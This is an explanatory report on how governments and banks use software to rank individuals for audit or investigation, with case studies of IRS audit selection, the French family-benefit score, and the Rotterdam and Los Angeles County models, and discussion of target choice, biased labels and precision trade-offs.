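# Automated risk ranking of individuals by governments and financial institutions

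## What risk ranking of individuals is and who uses it

Risk ranking of individuals is the use of software to rank a large population by suspicion, so that officials or bank staff examine the people at the top first. The software gives each person, claim, tax return or transaction a risk score, a number expressing how likely or how large a suspected problem is. The formula can be quite simple. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), adds up weights for the items on a tax return. In its staff manual, the IRS (2006) calls the result a measure of "examination potential". A higher score generally means that an audit is likely to find more.

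In this report, the cut-off is the score or rank above which the software passes cases to staff. Each case it passes on is a flag, which banks call an alert. Selection is the step that determines who is investigated, and it is separate from the decision that ends the investigation.

An investigation is whatever staff then do to establish the facts, from a letter asking for payslips to a home visit. Institutions do not always count investigations the way the people investigated would. For example, the IRS reported 102,484 audits at its service centers in 1975, and a further 1.2 million "limited contacts" in which no examiner had inspected the taxpayer's records. In *Audit of Individual Income Tax Returns by the Internal Revenue Service* (1976), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted these contacts as audits too, reasoning that the average taxpayer would.

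### Ordering, recommending and deciding

Some software only ranks cases, and staff decide what to do about the people on the list. One example is the score used by CNAF, the national fund that runs French family benefits. CNAF's technical account, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), describes monthly scores for all recipients and a list, ordered from highest score to lowest, that inspectors consult when choosing whom to check.

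Other software recommends an outcome or a next step, which staff can accept or reject. The Treasury minister Murray (2025) explained in *Revenue and Customs*, a written answer to Parliament, that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax office, has systems that suggest what to do next about a debt.

Software can also make decisions without anyone first looking at the individual case. French benefit offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024, and CNAF classes 92 per cent of them as automatic corrections after an exchange of data with another body, such as the unemployment agency.

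Of these, ordering has the least effect on the outcome of a case. But when staff can reach only the top of the list, the order largely determines who is investigated at all.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a benefit office pays 200,000 households, and one of them belongs to Nadia, who works irregular hours in a warehouse and lives with her grown son. Every month the office's computers gather the data it already holds on her: declared income, benefits received, the ages of the people in the household, and recent changes. A formula turns this data into a score, which ranks her 412th.

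The office has enough investigators to open 300 cases a month. Its reviewers usually discard about half of the households they review, so the manager sets the cut-off at rank 600. Because the staffing budget determines the cut-off, the 600th household may not be much more suspect than the 601st.

A reviewer opens Nadia's file, sees wages that jump from month to month, finds no explanation and keeps her on the list. An investigator writes to ask her for two years of payslips and bank statements. Nadia spends two weekends finding them. The figures match what she declared, so the investigator closes the case and records "no error".

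An office can use the results of its investigations to revise the formula. CNAF instead builds its model from checks on randomly chosen households and then leaves it unchanged for several years.

Nadia's case is a false positive, a flagged case in which there is no problem. It lowers precision, the share of flagged cases in which the suspected problem is real. A household ranked around 9,000 may have a large undeclared income, but nobody opened its file. Such a household lowers recall, the share of all real problems that are among the flagged cases. An office that checks a few well-chosen cases can have high precision and still miss most of the real problems, and it cannot estimate its recall without checking cases below the cut-off.

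The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the problem. CNAF's score is meant to find households that received at least €600 too much over a period of six months or more. Its random checks for 2022 and 2023 found that 18 per cent of households had this problem. Terrorism among air travellers is rarer by many orders of magnitude. For scores of equal quality, the share of flagged people who are innocent rises as the problem becomes rarer.

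### A short history

The IRS was ranking taxpayers half a century ago. Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS* describes the process from inside the agency. In 1960, staff picked returns by hand, using criteria drawn from experience. They did not get through all the returns, and they reviewed the ones they read inconsistently. Computers then applied the same criteria to every return, which produced far more candidates than the IRS could audit. The agency therefore began to rank returns by the number of criteria each one met, which wrongly gave every criterion equal weight.

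The IRS replaced the count with the discriminant function, or DIF, a statistical formula that weights each item by how much it helps separate returns worth auditing from the rest. *The IRS Is Watching You*, an article from Statistics.com, dates the move to statistical modeling to 1969, while Hiniker dates full use to 1971.

In *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, Victor Lowe of GAO (1976) told Congress that computers scored every individual return and headquarters set a national cut-off. A district office that ordered 500 returns of a given class received the 500 with the highest scores. Examiners on temporary duty, known as classifiers, then read the returns and removed those that did not warrant an audit, for instance because attached papers explained the unusually large deduction behind a high score.

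In the late 1990s, the United States began using the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS) to score airline passengers from their booking data. CAPPS selected several of the hijackers on 11 September 2001, but selection then meant only extra screening of checked bags, so they could still board. The government later proposed a successor, CAPPS II, which would have printed a color code on each boarding pass and barred passengers coded red from the flight. The software would then have decided who could fly, not just ranked passengers by risk. Privacy objections ended the plan in 2004.

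The US Automated Targeting System, which rates cargo and everyone who crosses the country's borders, also dates from the late 1990s. The public learned of it only in November 2006, from a notice in the government's official gazette.

HMRC introduced Connect in 2010. The system cross-references tax records with data from banks, property registers, online marketplaces and other sources, and analysts search the result for undeclared income. The French family-benefit score dates from the same year, according to deputies who tabled an amendment against it in the Assemblée nationale. CNAF began using the current version in January 2026.

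### Who ranks people now

Tax offices look for undeclared income and false or mistaken returns. Tax Journal's *HMRC's annual report for 2025-26* cites the agency's accounts, which credit "AI-enabled analytics" with protecting £10 billion of tax in 2025–26. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that HMRC's total compliance yield, the money it attributes to enforcing the rules, was £50.2 billion that year. The £10 billion covers both better targeting and software that helps staff analyze documents, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of ranking. Pinsent Masons' *HMRC finds value in 'big data' after bringing in extra £4.6billion* gives a narrower figure from a freedom-of-information answer, in which HMRC attributes £4.6 billion to Connect cases in 2024–25. Neither figure shows how much the same investigators would have recovered from cases picked another way.

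Benefit agencies look mainly for overpayments, whether from fraud or from an honest mistake on a complicated form. The French score covers 13.8 million households in 2026.

Border agencies look for terrorists and other criminals among travelers, and the Automated Targeting System is the standard example. Child-protection services receive many reports about families and try to identify the children most likely to come to serious harm; Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a score for this in 2016. Some police forces have ranked people by how likely they are to commit or suffer violence, as Chicago's did until 2019. Banks monitor payments for signs of money laundering and other crime, and staff who find an alert convincing file a confidential report with the authorities.

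### The case for ranking

Investigators can examine only a small share of cases. The IRS received about 102 million individual returns in fiscal 1986 and audited 1.1 million, Hiniker reports. French benefit offices have about 700 sworn inspectors, who made 91,000 on-site checks in 2024. Somebody has to choose which cases to examine, and auditing a correct return wastes the taxpayer's time as well as the auditor's.

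Without a score, officials would still have to choose whom to examine. A later GAO review counted more than 30 methods for finding returns to audit in a single IRS division, including referrals, computer filters and leads from other audits. Each of these is a selection rule, as was the manual reading of 1960, though its content varied with the reader. Tip-offs depend on who has a resentful neighbor or former partner, and hunches can reflect an official's prejudices without leaving a written record. In fiscal 1975 IRS examiners personally picked a tenth of the returns that district offices audited, and the form they used gave no written reason, as Lowe told Congress. Outsiders can at least inspect a formula if the agency publishes it, as CNAF did in January 2026, including the weights.

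The IRS also tested its score before adopting it. Staff applied the score, the two older computer methods and manual review to the same 13,000 returns from an earlier year. Auditors then examined every return that any of the methods had picked, which made this a good design for comparing them. According to Hiniker, who was writing about his own agency and gives no figures for the margin, the score did best at finding returns with a large change in tax.

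The DIF score outperformed the alternatives of the 1960s, but that does not show how it compares with other methods. TIGTA (2020), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, looked at 1,142 audited returns with business losses of $100,000 or more and found an average assessment of $53,183. IRS projects aimed at such returns were also more productive than audits selected by DIF. A one-line rule seems to have done better than the formula, at least on money recovered, and TIGTA called for more research into whether the IRS should shift its effort.

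Another objection is that ranking is unfair because inspectors repeatedly check the same kinds of household, whereas random selection spreads the burden evenly. The French deputies' amendment would have required random selection wherever officials had no information pointing to fraud. Random selection should find fewer errors per check than ranking if the score works at all, but with a base rate of 18 per cent it would still find errors in nearly one check in five. CNAF answers that it would also lead to more checks on households with no income, which have less to misreport than households with low and variable earnings.

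This has not persuaded the 25 organizations that have asked France's highest administrative court to ban the score as discriminatory, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital-rights group that is one of the 25. CNAF has promised to compare its score with a random draw and with a simple rule that checks the households receiving the most money. Unlike totals of recovered money, comparisons like these can show whether a ranking works better than simpler ways of choosing whom to check.

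### The claim that software only speeds up analysts

Institutions that rank people usually describe the software as an aid that saves staff time and leaves the decision to a person. Murray told Parliament that HMRC used such techniques to "drive productivity" and that all its compliance tools kept a "human in the loop". CNAF's press file *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) says that the decision to check someone "reste humaine" (remains human).

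In an office that examines only one case in a hundred, risk-ranking software may change who is investigated as well as when. The claim that the software only speeds things up implies that the same people would have been investigated later without it. That can be true in an office that eventually examines every case, because the order then affects only the dates.

A more modest version is that a person makes the choice, using the score as one aid among several. For this to be true, reviewers would have to reject high-scoring cases fairly regularly, for their own reasons, and people lower on the list would need a real chance of being selected. IRS classifiers could remove a return from the batch, but they received no returns through DIF that scored below the national cut-off. Nobody knew how much difference the classifiers made. Lowe testified that past evaluations had "virtually ignored the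 classifier", and the IRS did not seem eager to find out.

French inspectors have more freedom. They may use other information and depart from the list, and they plan their rounds to save on travel. An inspector who skips a household because it is too far away has used discretion but has not reviewed the score. CNAF plans to count how many households remain unchecked after several months, broken down by risk score and population group. If the count shows that inspectors check nearly everyone at the top of the list and hardly anyone further down, they are carrying out a selection that the software has already made. The minutes of a November 2025 meeting of the fund's ethics committee mention a "real risk" that a decisive score would legally count as an automated decision even with a person involved (CNAF, 2025).

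CNAF also says that fewer than 1 per cent of its checks start from the score. That percentage is based on all 31.5 million checks in 2024, nearly all of which were automatic data corrections. The score led to 6.5 per cent of the checks carried out by staff, by CNAF's count, and 46 per cent of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

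## What a risk score predicts and what it learns from

Before an agency can use a score to choose whom to inspect, someone has to decide what the score should predict. CNAF's threshold of €600, for example, leaves out a household that was overpaid by €500, and it treats a misread form the same way as a lie. Another agency might look only for deliberate fraud, or for the errors that cost it the most. The choice of target changes who ranks highest, so it is a policy decision, even if a statistician makes it.

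### Probability, amount and cost

Suppose one taxpayer, Ana, has a 60 per cent chance of owing an extra $500, and another, Ben, has a 20 per cent chance of owing an extra $10,000. Multiplying the chance by the sum gives the expected amount, which is $300 for Ana and $2,000 for Ben. A tax office audits Ana first if it ranks by probability and Ben first if it ranks by expected amount.

Either ranking can be right, depending on the office's goal. If the office audits 100 people like Ana, it finds about 60 errors and recovers about $30,000. If it audits 100 people like Ben, it recovers about $200,000, but about 80 of those people made no error. An office that mainly wants to leave honest taxpayers alone should rank Ana higher, and one that needs the money should rank Ben higher.

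Costs can reverse the order again. Suppose a letter to Ana costs the office $20 and an interview with Ben costs $400. Ana's case then brings in an expected $15 per dollar spent and Ben's $5, so an office that ranks by return on its spending would put Ana first.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues tested how these choices would affect American taxpayers. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of people the IRS had picked at random, which gave them a sample of the whole population. They trained several models on three quarters of these returns and used them to rank the rest. They simulated auditing the top 0.644 per cent, the IRS's average audit rate in those years, and scaled the results up to the whole country. A return counted as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200.

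One model was a linear formula similar to the IRS's long-standing DIF. The others were random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the tax return).

| Model and what it predicts | Tax found per year | Audits that found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, probability of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, probability of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
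| Gradient boosting, probability of an error | $4.1 billion | 4.2% |
| Random forest, amount of the error | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |
| Gradient boosting, amount of the error | $10.2 billion | 20.0% |

The random forest that predicted probability did so accurately, and fewer than four in a hundred of the audits it selected found nothing. But it raised half as much money as the older formula and picked nobody from the top fifth of incomes. In the random audits, errors were most frequent and largest on average among people with high incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that the model instead picked the returns whose errors were easiest to predict. A model may assign a near-certain probability of error to a simple return with a wrong claim, and a much lower one to a complicated return with several sources of income, so ranking by probability favors the simple return.

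When the same kind of model predicted the amount instead of the probability, the audits moved toward high earners and revenue more than tripled, but between a fifth and a quarter of the audits found no error. Black and colleagues also tried keeping the probability model and adding standard fairness constraints to make it treat income groups more evenly. This worked far less well than changing what the model predicted, and two of the three constraints cut revenue to less than $0.7 billion.

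They then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million and ranked people by return per dollar. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so every model now picked low earners almost exclusively. The result resembled IRS practice in 2014, when the agency audited the lowest earners more often than anyone except people reporting nearly $1 million. Audits of low earners are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to do them by letter and treats a failure to reply as an admission. The calculation leaves out what an audit costs the person audited.

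Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's models, so their experiment cannot show which of these choices produced the real pattern. But the old-style formula did not reproduce the concentration on low earners, which suggests that something else caused it.

### Which errors count

An agency that ranks by amount still has to decide which money to count. Taxpayers can underpay by hiding income or by claiming a credit they aren't entitled to. The largest credit of this kind in the United States is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax owed, the government pays out the difference. About 31 million households receive it.

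*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not know anyone's race. The main data covered about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits.

Since the returns do not record race, Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood, using Bayes' rule:

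P(Black | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Elzayn and colleagues made the same calculation for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results to add up to 1. Suppose that 12 per cent of people are Black, and that a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighborhood twice as common. Together these clues multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by twelve, from 12:88 to 144:88, which is a probability of about 62 per cent. The method assumes that the three clues are independent within each group. They probably are not, but Elzayn and colleagues found much the same gap when they used the neighborhood alone.

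Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the audit gap in two ways. In the first, they counted a taxpayer with a 62 per cent probability of being Black as 0.62 of a Black taxpayer and 0.38 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, but it tends to understate the gap because it mixes the groups. In the second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compared its values at 0 and 100 per cent. This tends to overstate the gap because, even among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black faced more audits. They confirmed the direction of both errors by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, which include race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.

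Most of the gap in audit rates came from people who claimed the EITC. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. That disparity accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in the main breakdown, though other breakdowns gave shares from 32 to 83 per cent. Only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than other people.

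Individual prejudice is unlikely to explain why Black claimants were audited more often, because software selected most of these returns without a person looking at them. Differences in how much people owed don't fully explain it either. Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underpaid by similar amounts and found higher audit rates for Black claimants at every level of underpayment.

To find the cause, they used the random audits to simulate different ways of selecting claimants. Each simulation audited 1.45 per cent of claimants, as the IRS did in 2014, and only the ranking changed. Some rankings used a model's predictions, and others used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, to show what a perfect model would do. The rates below come from the first, lower estimate of the gap.

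| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model selected Black claimants at well over twice the rate of others when it predicted overclaimed credits, but at a lower rate than others when it predicted all underpaid tax. Predicting all underpaid tax also raised the average underpaid tax per selected return from $5,952 to $10,164.

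The two targets pick out different mistakes. A large overclaim usually involves a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and Elzayn and colleagues estimate that about 27 per cent of Black claimants make this error, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants. One likely reason is that the law generally doesn't let people claim the child of a partner they live with but have not married, even if they help to support the child. The largest sums of underpaid tax come from people, most of them not Black, who have substantial business income and hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit. There is no limit on how much income a person can hide, whereas an overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit.

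The target explains only part of the gap. Even perfect prediction of overclaims would have produced a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, and the actual gap was nearly 2. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that poor data widened the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming them, and the father's name is missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

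The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the case against its choice of target is indirect, though still quite strong. Public documents describe the main selection program as a search for ineligible credit claims, and the simulated model with that target came close to reproducing the real audit rates.

The IRS could defend its focus on the EITC on the grounds that about a quarter of EITC payments are improper and the government has named the credit as a priority. Stopping a refund is also easier than collecting a debt later, a difference the simulations leave out. But a dollar of tax hidden from the IRS costs the Treasury as much as a dollar of overclaimed credit, and Congress does not require the IRS to put the credit first.

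Cost may be the more serious obstacle. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with about $23 for other EITC audits. Switching targets would raise the share of these more expensive audits from 3 to 93 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

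### What the IRS has changed since

Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps for other tax years up to 2018. The IRS accepted the general finding in 2023, after a first version of the study came out. Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote in a letter to the Senate, quoted by L.A. Focus, that the agency was considering a broader target than EITC overclaims.

That September the IRS (2023) promised to conduct fewer audits by letter that focus on the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scoring treats information about where children live, and was piloting two alternative ways of selecting EITC cases. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes a new EITC risk score and an attempt to use health-insurance tax forms to fill in parents missing from the records. The committee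 did not have the data to judge whether any of these changes would narrow the gap.

The IRS cut EITC audits in fiscal 2024, but in May 2025 it still had no results from its two new models, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Fewer EITC audits should shrink the overall audit gap between Black and other taxpayers, since much of that gap came from EITC audits, but the reduction does not change which of the remaining claimants are ranked first for audit.

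The choice of target can also come up again when an agency decides how to measure success. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* reports that the IRS mainly judged its EITC selection system by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged, but judged the pilot of a new scoring model by revenue. A model that found Ben's $10,000 would look good on revenue but poor on the no-change rate. Outsiders may struggle to learn which measure takes priority. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, 65 of which were left out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or still research.

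### Rules, trained models and outliers

Once an agency has chosen a target, it needs a way to turn what it knows about people into scores. The oldest way is to write rules by hand. Staff might add 10 points to a tax return if the taxpayer claims a child whom someone else also claims, and 5 more if the address has changed. Such rules can be written without records of past investigations, and anyone with access can read them. But they are only as accurate as the beliefs of the people who wrote them, and they go out of date if nobody tests them.

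The IRS's main tool for choosing EITC audits, the Dependent Database, combines rules of this kind with risk scores. GAO found that some of the scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. FedScoop reports that GAO also found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the rules and filters.

In a supervised model, software works out the weights from old cases. The agency collects past investigations and records what it knew about each person beforehand and what the investigator found, which serves as the label. The software searches for the formula whose scores best match the labels, and developers test it on cases they kept back. The model can pick up combinations of facts that no official would have thought of, as well as the habits of the officials who produced the labels.

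Anomaly detection needs no labels. It compares each person with similar people and gives the highest scores to those who stand out. For example, a café would score high if it reported half the sales of other cafés of its size on the same street. The method helps detect new kinds of fraud, which have no past cases to learn from. But the low sales may have an innocent cause, such as the owner being ill for six months. And if every café on the street hides the same share of its sales, none of them looks unusual. Someone also has to decide which cafés count as similar and which figures to compare, so the method still involves choices about the target, though they are harder to see.

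Agencies can mix the three, for instance by feeding a trained model's score into a set of rules. An outsider who knows only that a system is called "AI" therefore knows very little about where its scores come from.

### What past investigations leave out

A supervised model is trained to predict its labels, but a label records only how an investigation ended. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75 per cent of EITC audits by letter ended in a finding of non-compliance because the taxpayer did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the answer was insufficient. Some of those taxpayers had surely overclaimed, but others may have moved house or not understood the letter. A model trained on such cases may partly be predicting who will not reply to a letter.

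The unit that handles most of these audits uses past results to plan new ones. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that GAO warned the unit might therefore keep selecting the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to respond. GAO did not measure how often this happens. IRS researchers had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others.

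The inputs can also include human judgments. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a supervised model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and described it in 2023. It used 315 pieces of information about each person and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions, such as notes on a person's appearance or ability to persuade others. The model could not process the text of the notes, and for some it recorded only whether the caseworker had written anything, so a compliment and a complaint could affect the score in the same way.

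Rotterdam's training data covered only people the city had already investigated. If a caseworker's bad impression of someone had helped prompt an investigation, it could influence the model twice, as an input and by affecting who was in the data. The score looked neutral and did not show whose opinion had gone into it.

An agency learns the outcome only for people it investigates, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a tax office has always checked plumbers and never retired teachers. Its records will contain many errors by plumbers and none by retired teachers. If the developers count every unchecked person as honest, the model will rate retired teachers as low risk. If they leave unchecked people out, the model will have no data on retired teachers. Ten more years of records would not solve either problem if the office kept checking only the same groups.

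An uneven pattern of checks can then perpetuate itself. Imagine two groups of equal size, each with errors in 5 per cent of cases. For historical reasons, an office gives the first group 80 checks and the second 20. It finds four errors in the first group and one in the second. If the manager divides next year's 100 checks in proportion to the errors found, the first group again gets 80 and the second 20. The split can continue indefinitely because each year's results appear to justify it.

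The loop depends on the office using the number of errors found instead of the rate. A careful analyst would notice that four out of 80 and one out of 20 are the same rate, and would move some of the checks. But small samples can mislead that analyst too. With a 5 per cent error rate, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 checks of the second group find no errors, compared with less than 2 per cent for 80 checks of the first group. If the office finds none in the second group, it may stop checking that group the following year, and it would then have no new results that could correct that decision.

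Rates are also hard to compare when an office chooses cases differently in each group. If it checks the first group broadly but the second only after a strong tip-off, it will find wrongdoing in a high share of the second group's cases even if that group's members are no less honest.

### Random audits

The remedy is to investigate some people at random, whatever their score or history. In the example, the office could choose 20 of its 100 yearly checks at random from both groups. About ten would fall in each group, so the records would keep including both. After a decade, the office would have roughly 100 random results for each group and could see that their error rates were about the same.

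The IRS does this through its National Research Program, which supplied the random audits that Black, Elzayn and their colleagues used. The program selects about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups of similar taxpayers, and examiners check them almost line by line. The IRS then weights each result so that the sample represents the whole country. It trains its DIF formula on these audits and not on its ordinary ones, which protects DIF from the loop described above. CNAF's random checks protect the French score in the same way.

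Random audits can miss income that a taxpayer has hidden well. The IRS uses a statistical adjustment to allow for this, and GAO reports that the adjustment nearly doubled one estimate of individuals' underreported tax, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Earlier research suggests that the audits miss more at high incomes. A model trained on them may therefore classify skilled evaders as compliant. Random checks also reveal little about very rare problems. If one person in 10,000 has the problem, 15,000 random checks will find only one or two cases on average.

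They are also expensive, because the agency spends skilled staff time on returns that nobody suspects. The people who filed those returns go through its most thorough kind of audit. The program has shrunk in recent years and is under pressure to shrink further.

The IRS runs separate audit operations to recover money and to measure how much tax goes unpaid. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to get more out of each audit by making a single selection that would do both. This is difficult because the model has to select some people there is little data on, while the agency wants it to pick the cases that bring in money.

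Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, still uses chance but tilts it toward high scores:

1. A random forest predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts returns with similar predictions into groups, or bins.
3. It draws a bin by lottery, in which bins with higher predicted amounts have better odds, and then picks a return at random from that bin.
4. After the audits, it divides each result by the probability that the return had of being selected.

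The last step, which statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation, corrects for the higher odds given to high-scoring returns. Suppose a high-scoring return had a one-in-two chance of selection and a low-scoring one had a one-in-fifty chance. A $100 error then counts as $200 on the first return and $5,000 on the second, because the second stands in for 49 others that weren't selected. Averaged over many draws, the estimate for the whole population is correct. This works only if every return has some chance of selection, so it can't correct an ordinary list with a strict cut-off. The agency can also adjust the odds, giving up some revenue for a steadier estimate.

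Henderson and colleagues tested Adaptive Bin Sampling on random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as if they were the whole population. Each year the software could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results only after a delay, as the IRS would. They repeated the test on 20 different subsamples. Random selection found $12.7 million over the period, and 53 per cent of the audits turned up less than $200. A "greedy" method that always took the highest predictions found $43.6 million, but its estimate of the average error in the population was off by 16 per cent. Adaptive Bin Sampling found $41.5 million, and its estimate was off by 0.4 per cent on average.

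On these figures, an agency could keep nearly all the revenue and still learn about the people it would normally ignore. But the 0.4 per cent is an average over many runs. The standard deviation across runs was 31 per cent, about twice that of a purely random sample, and a setting that gave up another $1 million reduced it to about 25 per cent. An agency gets only one run a year, so with 600 audits its estimate could easily be off by a quarter. A real program would have more audits, which should reduce the noise. But taxpayers would also change their behavior once they learned how the agency selects, and a simulation on old returns can't include that.

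Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was already using this and related research to improve how it selects audits. GAO has since reported that the agency is piloting AI to choose the returns for its research audits.

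## How scores become a list of people to investigate

Once an agency has scored everyone, it has to decide how far down the ranking to go. It can flag everyone above a fixed score, such as 80 out of 100. Or, like the office in Nadia's case, it can flag as many of the highest-scoring cases as its staff can handle.

If an office investigates everyone who scores above a fixed cutoff, such as 80, its workload varies, and extra cases wait in a queue when more people than usual exceed the cutoff. Investigating a fixed number of people keeps the workload steady, but the score that leads to an investigation then varies. The office may investigate a person who scores 78 one month and ignore the same score the next, because other people's scores have changed.

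The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used the second method for housing benefit, which local councils administer to help people on low incomes pay their rent. Under the *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), DWP scored every claim each month and marked the 400,000 with the highest scores. It paid councils £21.43 per review for up to 200,000 reviews over six months. A council with too few marked claims was supposed to continue with the next highest scores. The *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Indicator* (2021), also from DWP, gives a total of about three million claims, so the money covered roughly one claim in 15.

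### Precision, recall and lift

The formulas for precision and recall, and for a third measure called lift, are:

- precision = real problems among the flagged cases ÷ all flagged cases
- recall = real problems among the flagged cases ÷ all real problems in the population
- lift = precision ÷ base rate

Lift is the number of problems staff find using the list, divided by the number they would expect to find by drawing the same number of names at random. A lift of 1 means the list did no better than random selection.

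In a hypothetical example, a benefit agency pays 1,000,000 claimants, and 2 per cent of them (20,000 people) have a serious error in their claim. Staff can investigate 10,000 claims, so the agency flags the 10,000 with the highest scores. Staff investigate all of them and find 3,000 errors.

Staff investigated 10,000 people and found 3,000 of the 20,000 who had errors. Precision is therefore 3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 30 per cent, and recall is 3,000 ÷ 20,000, or 15 per cent. Random choice would have found about 200 errors, a rate of 2 per cent, so lift is 30 ÷ 2, meaning that staff found 15 times as many errors by using the score. Yet they investigated 7,000 people who had no error and did not investigate 17,000 who had one. Better software could only partly fix this, because even with a perfect ranking, 10,000 investigations would find only half of the 20,000 errors, a recall of 50 per cent.

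Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a list when the problem is rare. The agency could also report that its list classified 97.6 per cent of claimants correctly, since it left alone 973,000 people without an error and caught 3,000 with one. But flagging nobody would have classified 98 per cent correctly.

### When the problem is rarer

In the example, 15 per cent of claimants with an error score above the cut-off, and so do about 0.7 per cent of claimants without one (7,000 out of 980,000). Suppose the agency keeps the cut-off at that score, and these two shares stay the same while errors become more or less common. Precision is then:

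precision = (0.15 × base rate) ÷ (0.15 × base rate + 0.00714 × (1 − base rate))

| Base rate | People flagged | Real errors among them | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21,429 | 15,000 | 70% | 7 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 15 |
| 0.2% | 7,429 | 300 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.02% | 7,171 | 30 | 0.4% | 21 |

The score separates the two groups equally well in every row. Precision falls sharply because the number of blameless people above the cut-off stays near 7,000 while the number of real errors shrinks. Lift rises while precision falls, so a border agency looking for something very rare could truthfully report a lift of 20 even though nearly everyone it stopped was innocent.

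### When the list is longer

If the invented agency hires more staff and investigates 20,000 claims, the second 10,000 will have lower scores and, if the score works, fewer errors. If they contain 1,500 errors, recall rises from 15 to 22.5 per cent and precision falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent.

Los Angeles County's experience shows how much the length of a list can matter. The software company SAS built a score for the county, called AURA, to predict which children reported to child protection would die or suffer severe harm. SAS tested it by scoring old reports and then checking what had happened to the families. Michael Nash, a retired judge who headed the county's Office of Child Protection, told the county's supervisors in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (2017) that AURA had correctly identified 171 cases and produced 3,829 false positives. The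 county never used AURA on live cases, according to a column in WitnessLA.

The denominator comes from AURA's final report. Marie Cohen, a child-welfare analyst who supports the tool, cites the report in *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, published in The Chronicle of Social Change. The 171 cases came from flagging the top 10 per cent of referrals (reports to the agency) among families with an earlier referral, and they made up 76 per cent of the deaths and severe injuries. These figures imply about 40,000 referrals and 225 deaths and severe injuries, a base rate of 0.56 per cent. An earlier column, *No Risk in Trying New Approaches to Finding Children Most in Danger* (2016), gives the share of deaths and severe injuries caught by a shorter and a longer list, which is enough to estimate the other figures.

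| Length of list | Referrals | Deaths and severe injuries | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 400 | about 128 | about 32% | 57% | 57 |
| Top 10% | 4,000 | 171 | 4.3% | 76% | 7.6 |
| Top 20% | 8,000 | about 187 | 2.3% | 83% | 4.2 |

With the shortest list, the county would have had about 270 false positives instead of 3,829. Extending the list from the top 10 to the top 20 per cent would have added 4,000 referrals and about 16 events, fewer than the 22 or so expected among 4,000 referrals chosen at random.

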